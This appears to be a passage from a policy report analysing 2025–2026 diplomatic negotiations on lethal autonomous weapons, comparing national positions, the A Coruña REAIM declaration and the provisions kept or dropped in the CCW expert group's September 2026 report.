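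A well-tested munition might recognise an enemy radar more accurately than a tired operator, but Russia gave no figures to show how often machines do better. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in early 2026 that frontier AI systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", as Varella reports. Amodei was talking about general-purpose AI, so his remark has little bearing on a simple signal-matching program. The better reply to Russia is that an accurate munition can still be supervised. Adding an abort link does not make it less accurate, although the link may be less useful if the enemy can jam it.

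Another argument is that a fixed standard of control would rule out useful defences. A ship facing dozens of incoming missiles has only seconds to respond, too little time for anyone to approve each interception. Russia similarly maintains that highly automated systems need their automation to work in fast-moving combat. This is a good argument against requiring approval for every shot, but few supporters of a treaty want that. The Pentagon's exemption for supervised defensive systems that target equipment describes them quite precisely, and a treaty could borrow its wording.

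Part of the dispute is about which weapons the rules should cover. *Make It or Break It* (Varella, 2025) reports that in September 2025 the United States, Russia and Israel, along with China, India and others, insisted on keeping the word "lethal" in the characterisation. Their opponents replied that humanitarian law does not classify weapons by lethality, which is an effect of using a weapon and not a feature of it. A narrow reading of "lethal" might exempt the radar-hunting munition because its purpose is to destroy equipment. France and several other delegations also pointed out that including a weapon in the characterisation does not prohibit it.

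The worry that a fixed standard would soon be outdated is more serious. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the software-driven "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, should count as a weapon system in its own right. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* favours tighter definitions within the existing directive. If specialists already want to revise definitions from 2023, a treaty that takes years to amend could also become outdated. Negotiators could reduce this risk by specifying what people must be able to do and saying less about the technology. Whatever software a munition runs in ten years, a commander will still need to know where it may strike, limit how long it searches and, if the treaty requires it, call off the attack.

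## States that want human involvement fitted to the context: Europe, East Asia and China

The British, Dutch, French, German, Japanese and South Korean governments all say that people must stay involved in military uses of AI. They want the degree of supervision to depend on the weapon, its task and its surroundings rather than on one rule for every system, and they expect much of the human involvement to happen long before an attack. China uses stronger language, insisting that weapons stay under human control at all times, but it would ban very few of them and let each state choose how to regulate the rest.

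The six governments differ on treaties. In 2025, France and Germany supported negotiations based on the Group of Governmental Experts' text. That April, South Korea thought it premature to set legally binding rules for military AI before governments agreed on what responsible use means.

### Why the amount of involvement should vary

The Netherlands makes the case most bluntly, heading one passage of its submission to the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2025) "More human control does not ensure more responsible artificial intelligence". It wants "context-appropriate human judgment and control", the formula that the Group has been negotiating under a Dutch chair, but sees no single way to achieve it. In its view, some systems need a person in direct control, while others can run with considerable autonomy. The Netherlands would decide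 case by case, considering the operational context, the system's parameters, how people and machines interact, and the effect on the system's ability to operate autonomously in hostile environments.

The last of these factors concerns military usefulness. If an enemy jams radio links, a person will find it harder to stay in contact with the radar-hunting munition, so this factor is a reason for less control whether or not civilians live nearby. Dutch officials would have to weigh it against the others, but the submission does not explain how.

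Ermert (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reports that Jeroen van der Vlugt, the Dutch defence ministry's chief information officer, went further in February 2026. He called the rule that a human must trigger a weapon outdated, even for conventional weapons, and wanted rules that clearly define responsibility across the chain of command and the life cycle. He is right that the rule does not fit all conventional weapons, since no operator triggers a landmine. But clear responsibility mostly helps investigators find out who made a mistake after an attack, and does not give anyone the means to prevent the mistake.

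Britain and South Korea prefer the word "involvement", which is broader than "judgement" or "control". A design meeting or a training course could count as involvement, but few people would call either control over an attack. South Korea narrows the word somewhat by saying that it includes measures for human judgement and control over the use of force. Britain says that the nature of human involvement will vary with the capability, the operational environment and the context of use.

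Germany wants something more specific, a "framework of human control" made up of steps that place clear boundaries around what an algorithm may do. It considers this framework necessary for any weapon to comply with humanitarian law. The munition's signal library, search area and two-hour limit are boundaries of this kind. In practice, Germany's position may be close to India's view that decisions made before launch can be enough, although Germany builds its policy around the word "control", which India asked the Group to delete. Germany also says that control involves some judgement as well as technical measures.

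### From design to review

Japan wants states to give each military AI capability an explicit, well-defined use and to engineer it for that use. For the munition, officials would specify in writing that it attacks military radars, and engineers would build the library to match. Japan's defence ministry published a Basic Policy in July 2024 that lists seven fields for AI, including command and control and the identification of targets. Under that policy, AI supports human decisions and human involvement is essential. The ministry also draws on Japanese guidelines for civilian businesses to reduce risks such as bias.

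France connects the stages more closely than the others do. During design, it would have specialists analyse the risks and classify a system by how critical its functions are. Officials would certify the system for defined uses and repeat the checks at intervals that depend on the stakes. Lawyers would review a weapon again whenever a new component might significantly change its effects. A new signal library could well trigger such a review, which would help when technicians change a weapon after lawyers have approved it.

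France also asks that an operator or commander be able to use their own judgement to check whether a system's results comply with orders and the law. This is one of the most concrete demands in the six submissions, but it suits decision-support software better than autonomous weapons. An officer can examine a recommended target before ordering a strike, but can check the target chosen by a munition that attacks radars only if the munition reports its choice and waits before diving. France acknowledges that appropriate control is hard to define without restricting what the technology can do. Its standing Defence Ethics Committee considers such ethical problems.

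The Netherlands and South Korea put more weight on testing. The Netherlands wants states to check that a system behaves as designed in the setting where they plan to use it. It warns that software poorly adapted to its context, or even to military jargon, could oversimplify decisions. South Korea also wants formal accreditation before use, continuous monitoring afterwards, and staff who can trace how a system reached its output.

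| Government | Design and development | Testing | Deployment and use | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Apply ethical principles, including bias and harm mitigation | Show that systems are robust and reliable | Fit human involvement to the capability, environment and use | Apply existing legal and safety processes to AI |
| Netherlands | Build in safeguards such as traceability | Test and validate for the specific use | Decide the degree of judgement and control case by case; train staff first | Use AI to help investigate civilian casualties |
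| South Korea | Keep people involved; govern data from collection to deletion | Verify, validate and accredit | Take measures for human judgement and control; staff understand the outputs | Monitor continuously under national oversight |
| Japan | Define each use and engineer for it | Supports the Political Declaration, which includes rigorous testing | AI supports human decisions | Supports the Declaration's legal reviews |
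| France | Analyse risks and classify systems; use data under national control | Certify for defined uses | Operator or commander checks results against orders and law | Repeat legal reviews after major changes; correct and retrain |
| Germany | Set boundaries for the algorithm | Ensure reliability and robustness throughout the life cycle | Combine technical control with judgement, according to context | Keep systems traceable and people accountable |

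The defence ministries apply these ideas through different kinds of policy. Britain has the most detailed instructions described in the submissions. It set out five ethical principles in its policy "Ambitious, safe, responsible", and in November 2024 it published a manual, "Dependable artificial intelligence (AI) in defence", with instructions for ministry teams on applying them. South Korea created a Defence Data and AI Committee in 2024 as its highest decision-making body on the subject. The German armed forces follow NATO's six principles of responsible use and the guidelines of a federal Data Ethics Commission. The Dutch have put much of their effort into international guidance, including through a Global Commission that drew up recommendations for states, armed forces and industry in 2025.

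National policies can also change quickly. On 10 June 2026, five days before the Geneva exchanges opened, Britain's defence leaders told staff that the country must adopt AI faster than its adversaries. Their letter, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), announced a taskforce whose projects include "AI-enabled swarms" of uncrewed systems. The letter calls responsible and ethical use of AI essential but does not mention human judgement or control. It promises to develop a legal and ethical framework, which it lists last among eleven actions on people and culture. Swarms will be a hard case for "context-appropriate" involvement, because one operator can hardly follow what each of dozens of aircraft is about to do.

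### The summit in A Coruña

*Pathways to Action* is the best statement of this approach that several governments have endorsed together. The document, which is not legally binding, came from the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held in A Coruña, Spain, on 4–5 February 2026. The Netherlands hosted the first summit in 2023 and South Korea the second in 2024.

REAIM never uses the phrase "human control", but its passage on human judgement says that decision-support systems should "support, not replace" a person's own judgement. How and how closely people are involved should suit the operational context, the system's function and technical characteristics, the risks and benefits, and "human factors such as training and fatigue". Including fatigue is sensible, because a tired operator may have the same screen and abort button as a rested one and still miss an ambulance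 parked beside the radar.

The recommendations for the early stages are more practical. States should ensure that "relevant personnel are actively involved in the development and testing phases", but the text leaves them to decide who is relevant. The munition's future operators might notice that their screen shows nothing of the buildings around a target while engineers could still redesign it, whereas involving only programmers would change very little. The text also recommends a familiarisation period before anyone uses a system in operations, risk assessments that states update as conditions change, and records that investigators can follow after an incident.

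China and the United States did not endorse the document at the summit, though 35 of the 85 countries attending did. About 60 countries, including the United States, had supported the outcomes of the earlier summits. Waldersee (2026), in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, gives several explanations for the lower number. Attendees said tension between the United States and its European allies had made some governments hesitate to sign joint agreements. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but fear restricting themselves while adversaries do not. Yasmin Afina of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, who advised on the process, said some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies.

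Afina's explanation is striking because the policies are still fairly undemanding. For example, states need only "consider" risk assessments, and would share information on national oversight only where this is consistent with national security.

Support grew afterwards. The *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) from Spain's Foreign Ministry lists 45 endorsing states, including all six governments discussed above. Austria, Ireland and Pakistan are also on the list, so a government can accept that human involvement should vary with context and still want a treaty to govern it.

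China sent a delegation to A Coruña but has not endorsed the text. According to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, the Beijing Daily reporter Jin Liang attributed this to concerns that "responsible use" is vague and that the rules would entrench Western technological dominance while China is still catching up. Jin also argued that states could not easily verify limits on secret capabilities. The Chinese foreign ministry's account of the summit does not give these reasons. The complaint about vagueness also applies to China's own principle of "people-centred" military AI, which is no more precise.

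### China's two categories

China's main proposal, in its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), is to divide autonomous weapons into unacceptable ones, which a legal instrument would prohibit, and acceptable ones, which states would regulate. An acceptable weapon could be highly autonomous, but it would have to remain under human control and comply with humanitarian law, and people would have to be able to suspend it "at any time". China listed five basic characteristics of an unacceptable weapon. A version of the radar-hunting munition with no radio link has at most three of them.

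| Trait | China's meaning | The munition with no radio link |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | It carries a sufficient lethal payload | Yes, although its target is equipment |
| Autonomy | No human intervenes or has control during the entire task | Probably, unless limits set before launch count as control |
| Impossibility of termination | Nobody can end the operation once it has started | Yes, although a timer ends it after two hours |
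| Indiscriminate killing | It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | No, because it attacks only signals in its library |
| Evolution | It learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond human expectations | No, because its library does not change in flight |

Critics object to China's suggestion to ban weapons only if they have "all of the five characteristics". Gerald Mako, a researcher at Cambridge University, calls this remarkably narrow in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026). A weapon that lacked just one trait would escape the ban, even if it could not reliably tell civilians from combatants. Lawfare had warned that a ban based on an earlier version of the list could be merely symbolic and might implicitly legitimise other autonomous weapons.

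The objection is sound. A weapon that kills regardless of its target is already unlawful under the rule of distinction, so China's ban, which requires four more traits, would cover fewer weapons than existing law does. Few commanders would want a weapon that nobody can stop and whose abilities grow beyond what they expect, so China would give up almost nothing by accepting the ban.

Some weapons also fit neither category. The munition with no link lacks two of the traits that would make it unacceptable, but it doesn't qualify as acceptable because nobody can suspend it in flight. China did not explain how it would treat such weapons. Mako thinks that China would permit them as long as there was "appropriate" human involvement, and Chinese officials would probably read their own proposal this way. Taken literally, though, the requirement that people be able to suspend a weapon at any time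 is stricter than the British or Dutch formula and close to Mexico's demand for a means of cancellation.

Chinese officials repeated the strict language in 2026. Ambassador Shen Jian told the June exchanges that all relevant weapon systems should remain under human control "at all times", according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026). Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026) reports that the defence ministry's spokesperson, Jiang Bin, used a similar phrase in March when asked about reports that Washington wanted unrestricted use of American companies' AI. Jiang said that giving algorithms the power to determine life and death erodes accountability and risks "technological runaway", according to TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits*. Yet China's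 proposed ban would not cover a weapon that chose human targets by itself if someone could switch it off.

China wanted to keep the ban narrow. It argued in 2022 that a weapon can have autonomy at some steps, from observing to acting, without being indiscriminate, so broad restrictions might weaken legitimate defence and even interfere with peaceful uses of the technology. It also argued that autonomy helps weapons survive and adapt when the battlefield changes. China (2025) again asked for a balance between "legitimate military security needs and humanitarian concerns" in its November paper for the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons.

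Mako suspects a simpler motive, that China wants to leave room for its military's own AI programmes. Both explanations could be true, since a government can sincerely believe its defence needs are legitimate and also want to protect particular weapons from regulation.

China told the General Assembly's disarmament committee in October 2025 that it would accept a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature", once states agree on a working characterisation of the weapons and on the scope of regulation (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons*, 2025). In its 2022 paper, China called for restraint in research on acceptable weapons, human-machine interaction throughout their life cycle, and thorough training for developers and users. But it left each country to decide on specific measures "based on their own national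 situation".

### Who decides what the context requires

Critics suspect that the whole approach lets each government set its own standard by appealing to "context", and that last phrase makes this explicit. Egypt's worry about states that profess human control while making their weapons more autonomous is quite relevant here. Russia attacked the idea from the opposite direction, complaining in its submission to the United Nations that notions such as "context-appropriate human control and evaluation" politicise the discussion. Since Russia wants states to choose their own forms of control, it might lose little by accepting the phrase.

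The usual reply is that no single standard fits both a ship's missile defence and a drone over a city. The ship's system fires at missiles over open water for seconds at a time, and its crew can switch it off. Having a person approve every shot would be too slow. The drone may have several minutes to spare and thousands of civilians beneath it. If limits set before launch were always sufficient, the drone could attack a vehicle outside a school without anyone looking at the street first.

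This reply is a sufficient answer to the demand for a uniform level of human involvement, but it does not show that each government should choose its own level. States could agree on different requirements for different situations. For example, they might allow supervised automatic fire against missiles at sea, but require someone to watch and be able to stop each attack in a populated area. China's 2022 paper suggested useful distinctions between offensive and defensive weapons, and between weapons that target equipment and those that target people.

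The proportionality rule in humanitarian law already allows for context. It sets no fixed number of acceptable civilian deaths, but every commander must apply the same test of excessive harm. "Context-appropriate" involvement has no equivalent test. The Dutch submission and the A Coruña document list factors to consider but do not say how any of them should affect what a commander does.

Any of the six governments could probably justify flying the munition without a radio link on a short flight over empty desert, under heavy jamming. For a two-hour search over a front full of towns, most of them would presumably want an operator who could call it off, or at least a much smaller search area. Their submissions don't clearly require either. A government determined to launch could argue that its signal library is accurate, its officers are well trained and jamming would make a link useless, and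 each of those points would count as context.

French certification is the most promising answer. If officials had tested and certified the munition only for open terrain, the context would restrict the commander, who would need a new evaluation before launching it over towns. The A Coruña text encourages the same practice by tying systems to the uses for which states have tested them. But a government under pressure at the front could certify its own munition for towns as well, and other states might never learn what tests the munition had passed.

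## What states agreed in 2026 and what they left open

The formula "context-appropriate human judgement and control" dominated the autonomous-weapons talks from 2025, but delegates seem to have altered it in the last week. On 4 September 2026 the Group of Governmental Experts agreed by consensus that complying with the law requires both control and human judgement. To reach consensus, delegates dropped several provisions that would have given commanders and engineers more specific duties. In November the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) extended the talks without deciding whether they should lead to a treaty.

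### Seven years of wording

Two of the eleven Guiding Principles the Group adopted in 2019 deal directly with the human role. Under one, humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot be transferred to machines, and states should consider this across a weapon's whole life cycle. Under the other, "human-machine interaction" should ensure that a weapon's use is lawful, but it may take various forms and occur at various stages of the life cycle. How much interaction is enough depends on factors such as the operational context and the weapon's capabilities. India's May 2025 working paper repeated the wording about various stages, so India could fairly present that part of its position as agreed language.

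In its 2023 report the Group added the word "control". States accepted that control over these weapons is needed to uphold humanitarian law, but did not specify who should exercise it or when. They also agreed that, when necessary, they should limit the types of target a weapon can engage and the duration, area and scale of its operation.

The Group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, introduced his rolling text in 2024. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025) lists new versions of all or part of it from March, May and September 2025. The 12 May version contained the compromise formula.

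The formula left much open. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, In den Bosch himself asked delegations whether the law always requires direct control or oversight while a weapon selects and engages a target. He also asked whether states that accepted "context-appropriate" were thereby acknowledging that people can sometimes exercise judgement and control "in a more indirect manner", for instance beforehand. That September, delegates were still debating what the term meant.

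Besides the limits on targets, time and area, the GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 attached several measures to the formula. A human had to assess the legal obligations, with "due regard for ethical considerations". The weapon could not significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning in flight. A separate provision called on states to ensure judgement and control across the life cycle.

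In den Bosch issued another version on 5 June 2026 and included it in a draft final report on 7 July. It was in some respects the most demanding text of 2026, because it required weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. But it was weaker on targeting, because it lacked the restriction to military objectives by nature, which the ICRC wanted to restore.

### The last week of talks

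When the final session opened on 31 August, in den Bosch told delegates that they had the room for only 30 more hours, according to a United Nations transcript. He skipped the usual general statements and started with the disputed paragraphs.

On Thursday 3 September he circulated a revised draft without the paragraph under which states shall not manufacture, acquire, stockpile or transfer weapons that nobody could use lawfully. He explained the change that day, according to the United Nations transcript. Few delegates objected to the paragraph's content, but some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty. Replacing it with "should" might have made existing obligations look optional, so he left the matter for future negotiations.

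Other changes that day were smaller. Under an earlier version, states would have ensured that people understood certain things about a weapon. In den Bosch thought understanding difficult to guarantee, so under the new version states would ensure only that these things "can be understood". He also adjusted several paragraphs because states have accepted different legal obligations, and trimmed one to avoid "dictating or interfering in internal matters".

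Many delegations said they could accept the text, but some warned against weakening it further. Switzerland called it a minimum basis and said further deletions could jeopardise the whole package. Brazil said any wholesale deletion or further dilution would be "untenable". Belgium said "the only way to build from here is up". Armenia welcomed the safeguards on reliability and bias.

Within about a day, the Group had cut the reference to reliability and much else, and none of the four governments blocked the report. They presumably judged a weaker text better than none, after three years of work and with the mandate expiring that night. Germany's delegate said afterwards that there had been many ways to derail the process.

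The decisive bargaining took place out of public view. In den Bosch moved the paragraphs on the human role to an informal meeting on Thursday evening, and there was no formal session on Friday morning. That day he announced that the Group would "stop the clock" and reconvene at 7.30 p.m. to finish. Stopping the clock probably explains why the report is dated 4 September, while AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) puts the agreement on Saturday the 5th.

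### What survived and what did not

The following week, delegates discussed the adopted report at a meeting to prepare for the CCW's Review Conference. The UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of that meeting, contains detailed accounts of what the Group kept and cut. The table compares these accounts with the earlier versions of the report.

| Provision | December 2025 | 2026 drafts | Adopted report |
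|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on use when people cannot anticipate and limit the effects | Included | Included | Dropped |
| Duty not to make, stockpile or transfer weapons that nobody could use lawfully | Included | Removed on 3 September | Absent |
| Restriction to military objects | Included | Removed by July | Absent |
| Human authorisation of major changes to a weapon's mission | Included | Apparently there until the last day | Dropped |
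| Predictability, reliability and traceability | Not named | Included | Dropped |
| New legal review after a major modification | Included | Included | Dropped |
| Reference to ethics | Included | Included | Dropped |
| Measures against bias | Included | Included | Kept |
| Human responsibility and accountability | Included | Included | Kept |

The ICRC's August paper cites paragraph numbers from the July draft. The deletion of 3 September moved the paragraph on human judgement and control from 36 to 35, so the paper's references to paragraphs after the deleted text do not match the numbering in the adopted report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. Paragraph 25, on what counts as an autonomous weapon, kept its number.

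#### The characterisation

Paragraph 25 covers weapons that can perform all three critical functions without their operator intervening, and it adds that the engagement "results in loss of life". Because the test is what a system can do, the paragraph includes a munition built to destroy radars if it can kill a radar's crew, even when it hits an empty vehicle.

Aurel Sari, writing for EJIL: Talk!, finds a different problem. Earlier drafts required a weapon's components to be "functionally integrated", but the adopted text refers only to their "operating together". In den Bosch thought the meaning was unchanged. Sari doubts this because the sensors, analysis programs and launchers in a network may work together in changing combinations. A sensor might count as part of an autonomous weapon merely because it could feed data into an attack. On a broad reading, the software that recommends a search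 area for the radar-hunting munition might count too, although most governments have treated such tools as a separate subject.

#### The bans

France and Spain said that the report follows the two-tier approach, while Cuba complained that it did not. Brazil said that the Group had kept prohibitions but diluted their language, which is probably the fairest description. According to the ICRC, the report mostly restates general rules of humanitarian law without turning them into operational guidance.

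The most important loss is the ban on using an autonomous weapon if people cannot anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires. Such attacks are still unlawful without it, because Additional Protocol I already prohibits attacks with weapons whose effects nobody can limit as that treaty requires, and Brazil described the deleted clause as derived from existing law. But the clause would have applied the rule to autonomous weapons by name and required that people be able to anticipate the effects as well as limit them. It would clearly have covered a commander who launches the munition over a town for two hours with no idea what might be parked beside the radars when it strikes.

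#### Judgement and control

The American, Brazilian, Norwegian, Singaporean and Turkish delegates described the final wording as "control and human judgement", and none of them used "context-appropriate". The final wording still joins "control" and "human judgement", though India had warned a year earlier against joining them.

The word order may matter, because "human" can apply to both nouns in "human judgement and control" but only to the second in "control and human judgement". India argued in March 2025 that software can exercise control, so a government might now claim that a timer supplies the control and a person supplies the judgement. The phrase "control and human judgement" does not by itself rule out this reading, but the reading is strained. France told the preparatory meeting that the report reaffirms that humans exercise control over these systems, and nobody contradicted it.

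Italy added that, under the report, people exercise judgement and control "directly or indirectly". "Indirectly" presumably covers choosing the munition's signal library and search area before launch. This seems to partly answer In den Bosch's 2025 question by allowing indirect control to count, but the Group did not settle whether indirect control can be enough for every attack.

The report lists some measures for putting judgement and control into practice. Norway called them basic and incomplete, and Panama regretted the loss of others that would have offered practical guidance. One missing measure concerned changes that a weapon makes to its own mission. Türkiye was still commenting on such a clause, paragraph 36(d), on Friday, but Norway and France listed it among the omissions the following week, so delegates apparently cut it in the final hours. Without it, the Group has not agreed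 that a person must approve before the munition widens its search area or adds a new kind of signal to its targets.

#### Predictability and explainability

Brazil, Ireland, Norway, Mexico and Cuba regretted that the report does not require autonomous weapons to be predictable or their behaviour to be traceable. Brazil said that every earlier version of the rolling text had contained such references, but neither term appears in the December 2025 version, which asked for people to understand a weapon's capabilities and limitations. The stricter terms were in the June 2026 version, and the Group then removed them.

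In den Bosch told the preparatory meeting that the life-cycle measures still rest on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. That is a weaker standard than reliability. If tests show that a munition dives on the wrong radar one time in five, officers who have read the results understand its limitations, but it is still unreliable.

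#### The life cycle

According to the chair's summary, the adopted measures to reduce risk apply at "various stages" of the life cycle, the same wording as in 2019. Cuba regretted that the Group had not kept a reference to meaningful human judgement and control throughout the life cycle. The report therefore fits poorly with India's statement to the June exchanges that judgement must continue throughout the cycle, although India called the agreed elements "strong and carefully balanced".

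The Group appears to have kept a paragraph on legal reviews of new weapons, but it dropped the requirement to review a weapon again after a major modification. If technicians load a new signal library into the munition, existing law may well require another review, but the 2026 report does not. France also listed the technical characteristics of tests among the subjects that still need work.

#### Responsibility

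The text on accountability changed least. The ICRC welcomed the report's affirmation that nobody can transfer accountability for decisions about autonomous weapons to a machine, which restates the 2019 principle. Brazil also mentioned measures to safeguard human responsibility. But Mexico wanted stronger provisions on accountability, and France said the Group still had to work out how to apply it in practice. Losing traceability also weakens this part of the text, because investigators would struggle more to establish who made a mistake if the weapon kept no traceable record.

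### Who wanted the cuts

Austria told the preparatory meeting that "a few delegations" had proposed many changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental. Neither Austria nor Ambassador in den Bosch named the delegations.

Delegates' statements give some clues about why states left points open. On 3 September the Group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, acknowledged that some delegations did not regard predictability and the related terms as agreed terms of humanitarian law. Russia had made that argument in writing in 2025. The American delegate said the same day that the text must state legal principles accurately and distinguish them from everything else, and noted that states are parties to different treaties. A rule drawn from Additional Protocol I would raise this difficulty, since the United States, Israel, India and Türkiye are not parties to it. The following week, the United States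 said that the Group had simply run out of time on the question of when and how to review modified weapons.

This suggests that some objections were to presenting a measure as law, though it doesn't prove who demanded a particular deletion. A government could object on those grounds and still test its own weapons for reliability, as the American directive requires.

### What Türkiye put on the record

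Before the Group adopted the report, Türkiye read out the conditions on which it would join the consensus. According to the UN transcript of 4 September, it said that references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards" and do not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. Türkiye understood "must" in the text to reflect existing obligations, which bind each state only as far as that state has accepted them. It did not accept that these passages express customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states whatever treaties they have joined.

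Türkiye also said that the Group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument, and that nothing in the report should require anyone to share source code or training data. Türkiye read paragraph 36(d) as allowing a weapon to act autonomously within mission parameters that a human had authorised beforehand.

At the preparatory meeting, Russia also repeated that states should choose their own methods of control, and Israel stressed that the outcome did not prejudge the nature of any instrument. Panama, by contrast, insisted that the elements must not be interpreted in a way that weakened existing prohibitions on indiscriminate weapons and attacks.

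None of these statements is a reservation in the strict sense. A reservation limits a state's own obligations under a treaty, and the Group's report is not a treaty and imposes no obligations. Consensus means only that no government objected to adoption. Türkiye's statement therefore did not change the text or bind anyone else to Türkiye's interpretation.

Türkiye can still point to its statement as an objection if a court or government later cites the report as evidence that customary law requires human control. If negotiators put the same words in a treaty, lawyers who consult the drafting history to resolve an ambiguity will find that at least one state accepted the words on the understanding that they added nothing.

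Ireland and Stop Killer Robots, on the other side of the debate, had already conceded Türkiye's point about constant control. Türkiye's point about legal standards has larger consequences. If control and human judgement add nothing to existing law, a commander who has followed the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions has necessarily exercised enough of both. The need for control and judgement could then never be a reason to require an abort link that those rules did not already require. The adopted text partly supports this reading, because delegates described control and judgement as means of upholding compliance with the law, not as separate duties.

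The explanation of paragraph 25 by the chair, In den Bosch, probably carries more weight than any national statement. He presented it before adoption as the understanding on which the whole Group had proceeded, and nobody challenged it when he invited comments. Colombia and Ireland later treated it as part of the basis for further work. He gave no similar explanation of the wording on control and judgement, where one might have been more useful.

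### Rival plans for the Review Conference

The report recommended that the CCW's Review Conference in November endorse the agreed elements, without prejudice to future discussions, and decide by consensus how the Group should continue. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged that the report did not fully reflect the Group's progress but was a sufficient foundation for negotiations. Many governments agreed, and debate shifted from the text to the next mandate.

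Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Norway and South Africa were among the states that wanted the conference to start negotiations. Most of them preferred a binding protocol. Norway proposed a mandate that could also produce guidelines, with separate expert meetings, as in the parties' talks on explosive remnants of war in the early 2000s. Panama saw little value in more discussion and wanted to cut the Group's meetings to five days if the conference only renewed the old mandate. The ICRC's representative said the old mandate was finished, calling it an "ex-mandate".

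The larger European states were more flexible. France said the new mandate could be for negotiations, but that it would work towards whatever could win consensus. It wanted experts to return to the missing provisions. Germany hoped to advance work on a "meaningful instrument" but did not specify its legal form. Britain asked for a mandate with broad support that built on the results so far. A paper by Belgium, France, Germany and Singapore had set out the options, which ranged from continuing the existing discussions to using Article 8 of the convention. Singapore warned that a treaty without the states most capable of building these weapons would hardly be effective.

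Peru's ambassador chaired the conference committee responsible for the subject. As a national delegation, Peru wanted a mandate bold enough to make progress but balanced enough to attract wide support. Løvold reported in the autumn that the committee's chair had proposed a 2028 deadline for concluding the talks, which would have addressed Egypt's demand for a fixed timeframe.

The United States asked for a mandate of several years, with more sessions each year and subgroups on legal and technical questions. It also wanted governments to voluntarily exchange information about how they apply the law to autonomous weapons. India made a similar suggestion about sharing national practice, and wanted the Group to have enough time to "continue deliberations". More meetings would allow more careful drafting, and the American delegation spoke of developing an instrument. But a long mandate with no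 commitment to negotiate would also postpone any rule that the United States disliked.

Russia was willing to endorse the report and continue in the same body, as long as that body remained "a forum for discussions". It still opposed new restrictions and considered it counterproductive to discuss the subject elsewhere. It kept to this position at the conference and also raised procedural objections there.

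### The mandate for 2027

The conference opened on 16 November. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that diplomats could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a legally binding ban. They agreed instead that the Group would elaborate an instrument by consensus, leaving its legal form undecided, and would meet in March and again in August and September 2027.

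This is a modest advance on the previous mandate, under which the Group could only formulate "elements" of an instrument. Delegates can now work on the instrument itself, which could turn out to be a protocol, a political declaration or a set of guidelines. A government that wants a treaty can reasonably say that this work amounts to negotiation, because nobody can elaborate an instrument without negotiating its terms. Russia or the United States can reply that they have not agreed to negotiate.

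Supporters of stricter rules can use the new mandate to try to restore the provisions dropped in September. Switzerland, Norway and the ICRC had all said that later talks should take up these provisions, and supporters can reuse the June 2026 version's wording on predictability and other points. However, the same consensus rule applies, so they will need the agreement of the governments that would not accept the provisions in September. States have also not decided that the result must be binding.

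## Can decisions made before launch stand in for control during an attack?

The September 2026 report did not settle whether controlling a weapon only through decisions made before launch is enough for every attack. Delegates had argued about this at an online consultation in May 2025. According to *Report on the virtual informal consultation of the GGE on LAWS* (Varella, 2025), Germany said people would mostly exercise control before a weapon selects and engages a target. Australia thought the law would not necessarily require control during those steps. Austria said control was always needed in both the development and engagement phases.

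### What the two sides disagree about

Few governments want a person to steer a weapon constantly, but all expect a commander to make a lawful decision at launch. Suppose the commander of the radar-hunting munition makes that decision with good intelligence and sensible limits. On one view, held in some form by India, a person who sets the type of target, the area and the time has already judged every possible strike within those limits. On the other view, a judgement covers only the facts known when it was made, so a person must be able to revise it if new facts appear before the strike.

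Human Rights Watch argued for the second view at the consultation, saying that people should exercise control at the time of attack, "not long before", because they must weigh civilian harm against military advantage in quickly changing surroundings. France took a middle position. It put most control in the early phases and in the limits set for the mission, but wanted operators to monitor the weapon's reliability during deployment and, in some situations, to be able to deactivate it when feasible.

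The military advantage of a strike can change after launch, as can the danger to civilians. The ICRC accepts that a commander who sends loitering munitions against radars as part of a larger attack on an air-defence system may weigh each strike in light of that attack. If the air force calls off the rest of the operation an hour later, destroying a single radar may be worth much less, but a munition with no radio link will keep searching for radars.

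Both sides can argue from the existing legal duty to do everything feasible to cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the attack is unlawful. The ICRC infers from this duty that instructions issued in advance are not sufficient precautions on their own. Someone defending reliance on decisions made before launch could answer that nothing becomes apparent to a commander who cannot see the target, and that cancelling is not feasible without a link to the weapon.

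The ICRC responds that attackers cannot use their choice of weapon as an excuse. If they could feasibly use another weapon that lets someone intervene and so reduces civilian harm, the law may require them to use it. This seems right, but for some attacks no such weapon is available. Human control then depends entirely on the decisions made before launch, so it matters how much those decisions can achieve.

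### What limits on area and time can achieve

Suppose testers expose the munition to 300 civilian emitters, such as harbour and weather radars, in independent trials, and it selects none of them as a target. The numbers here are illustrative.

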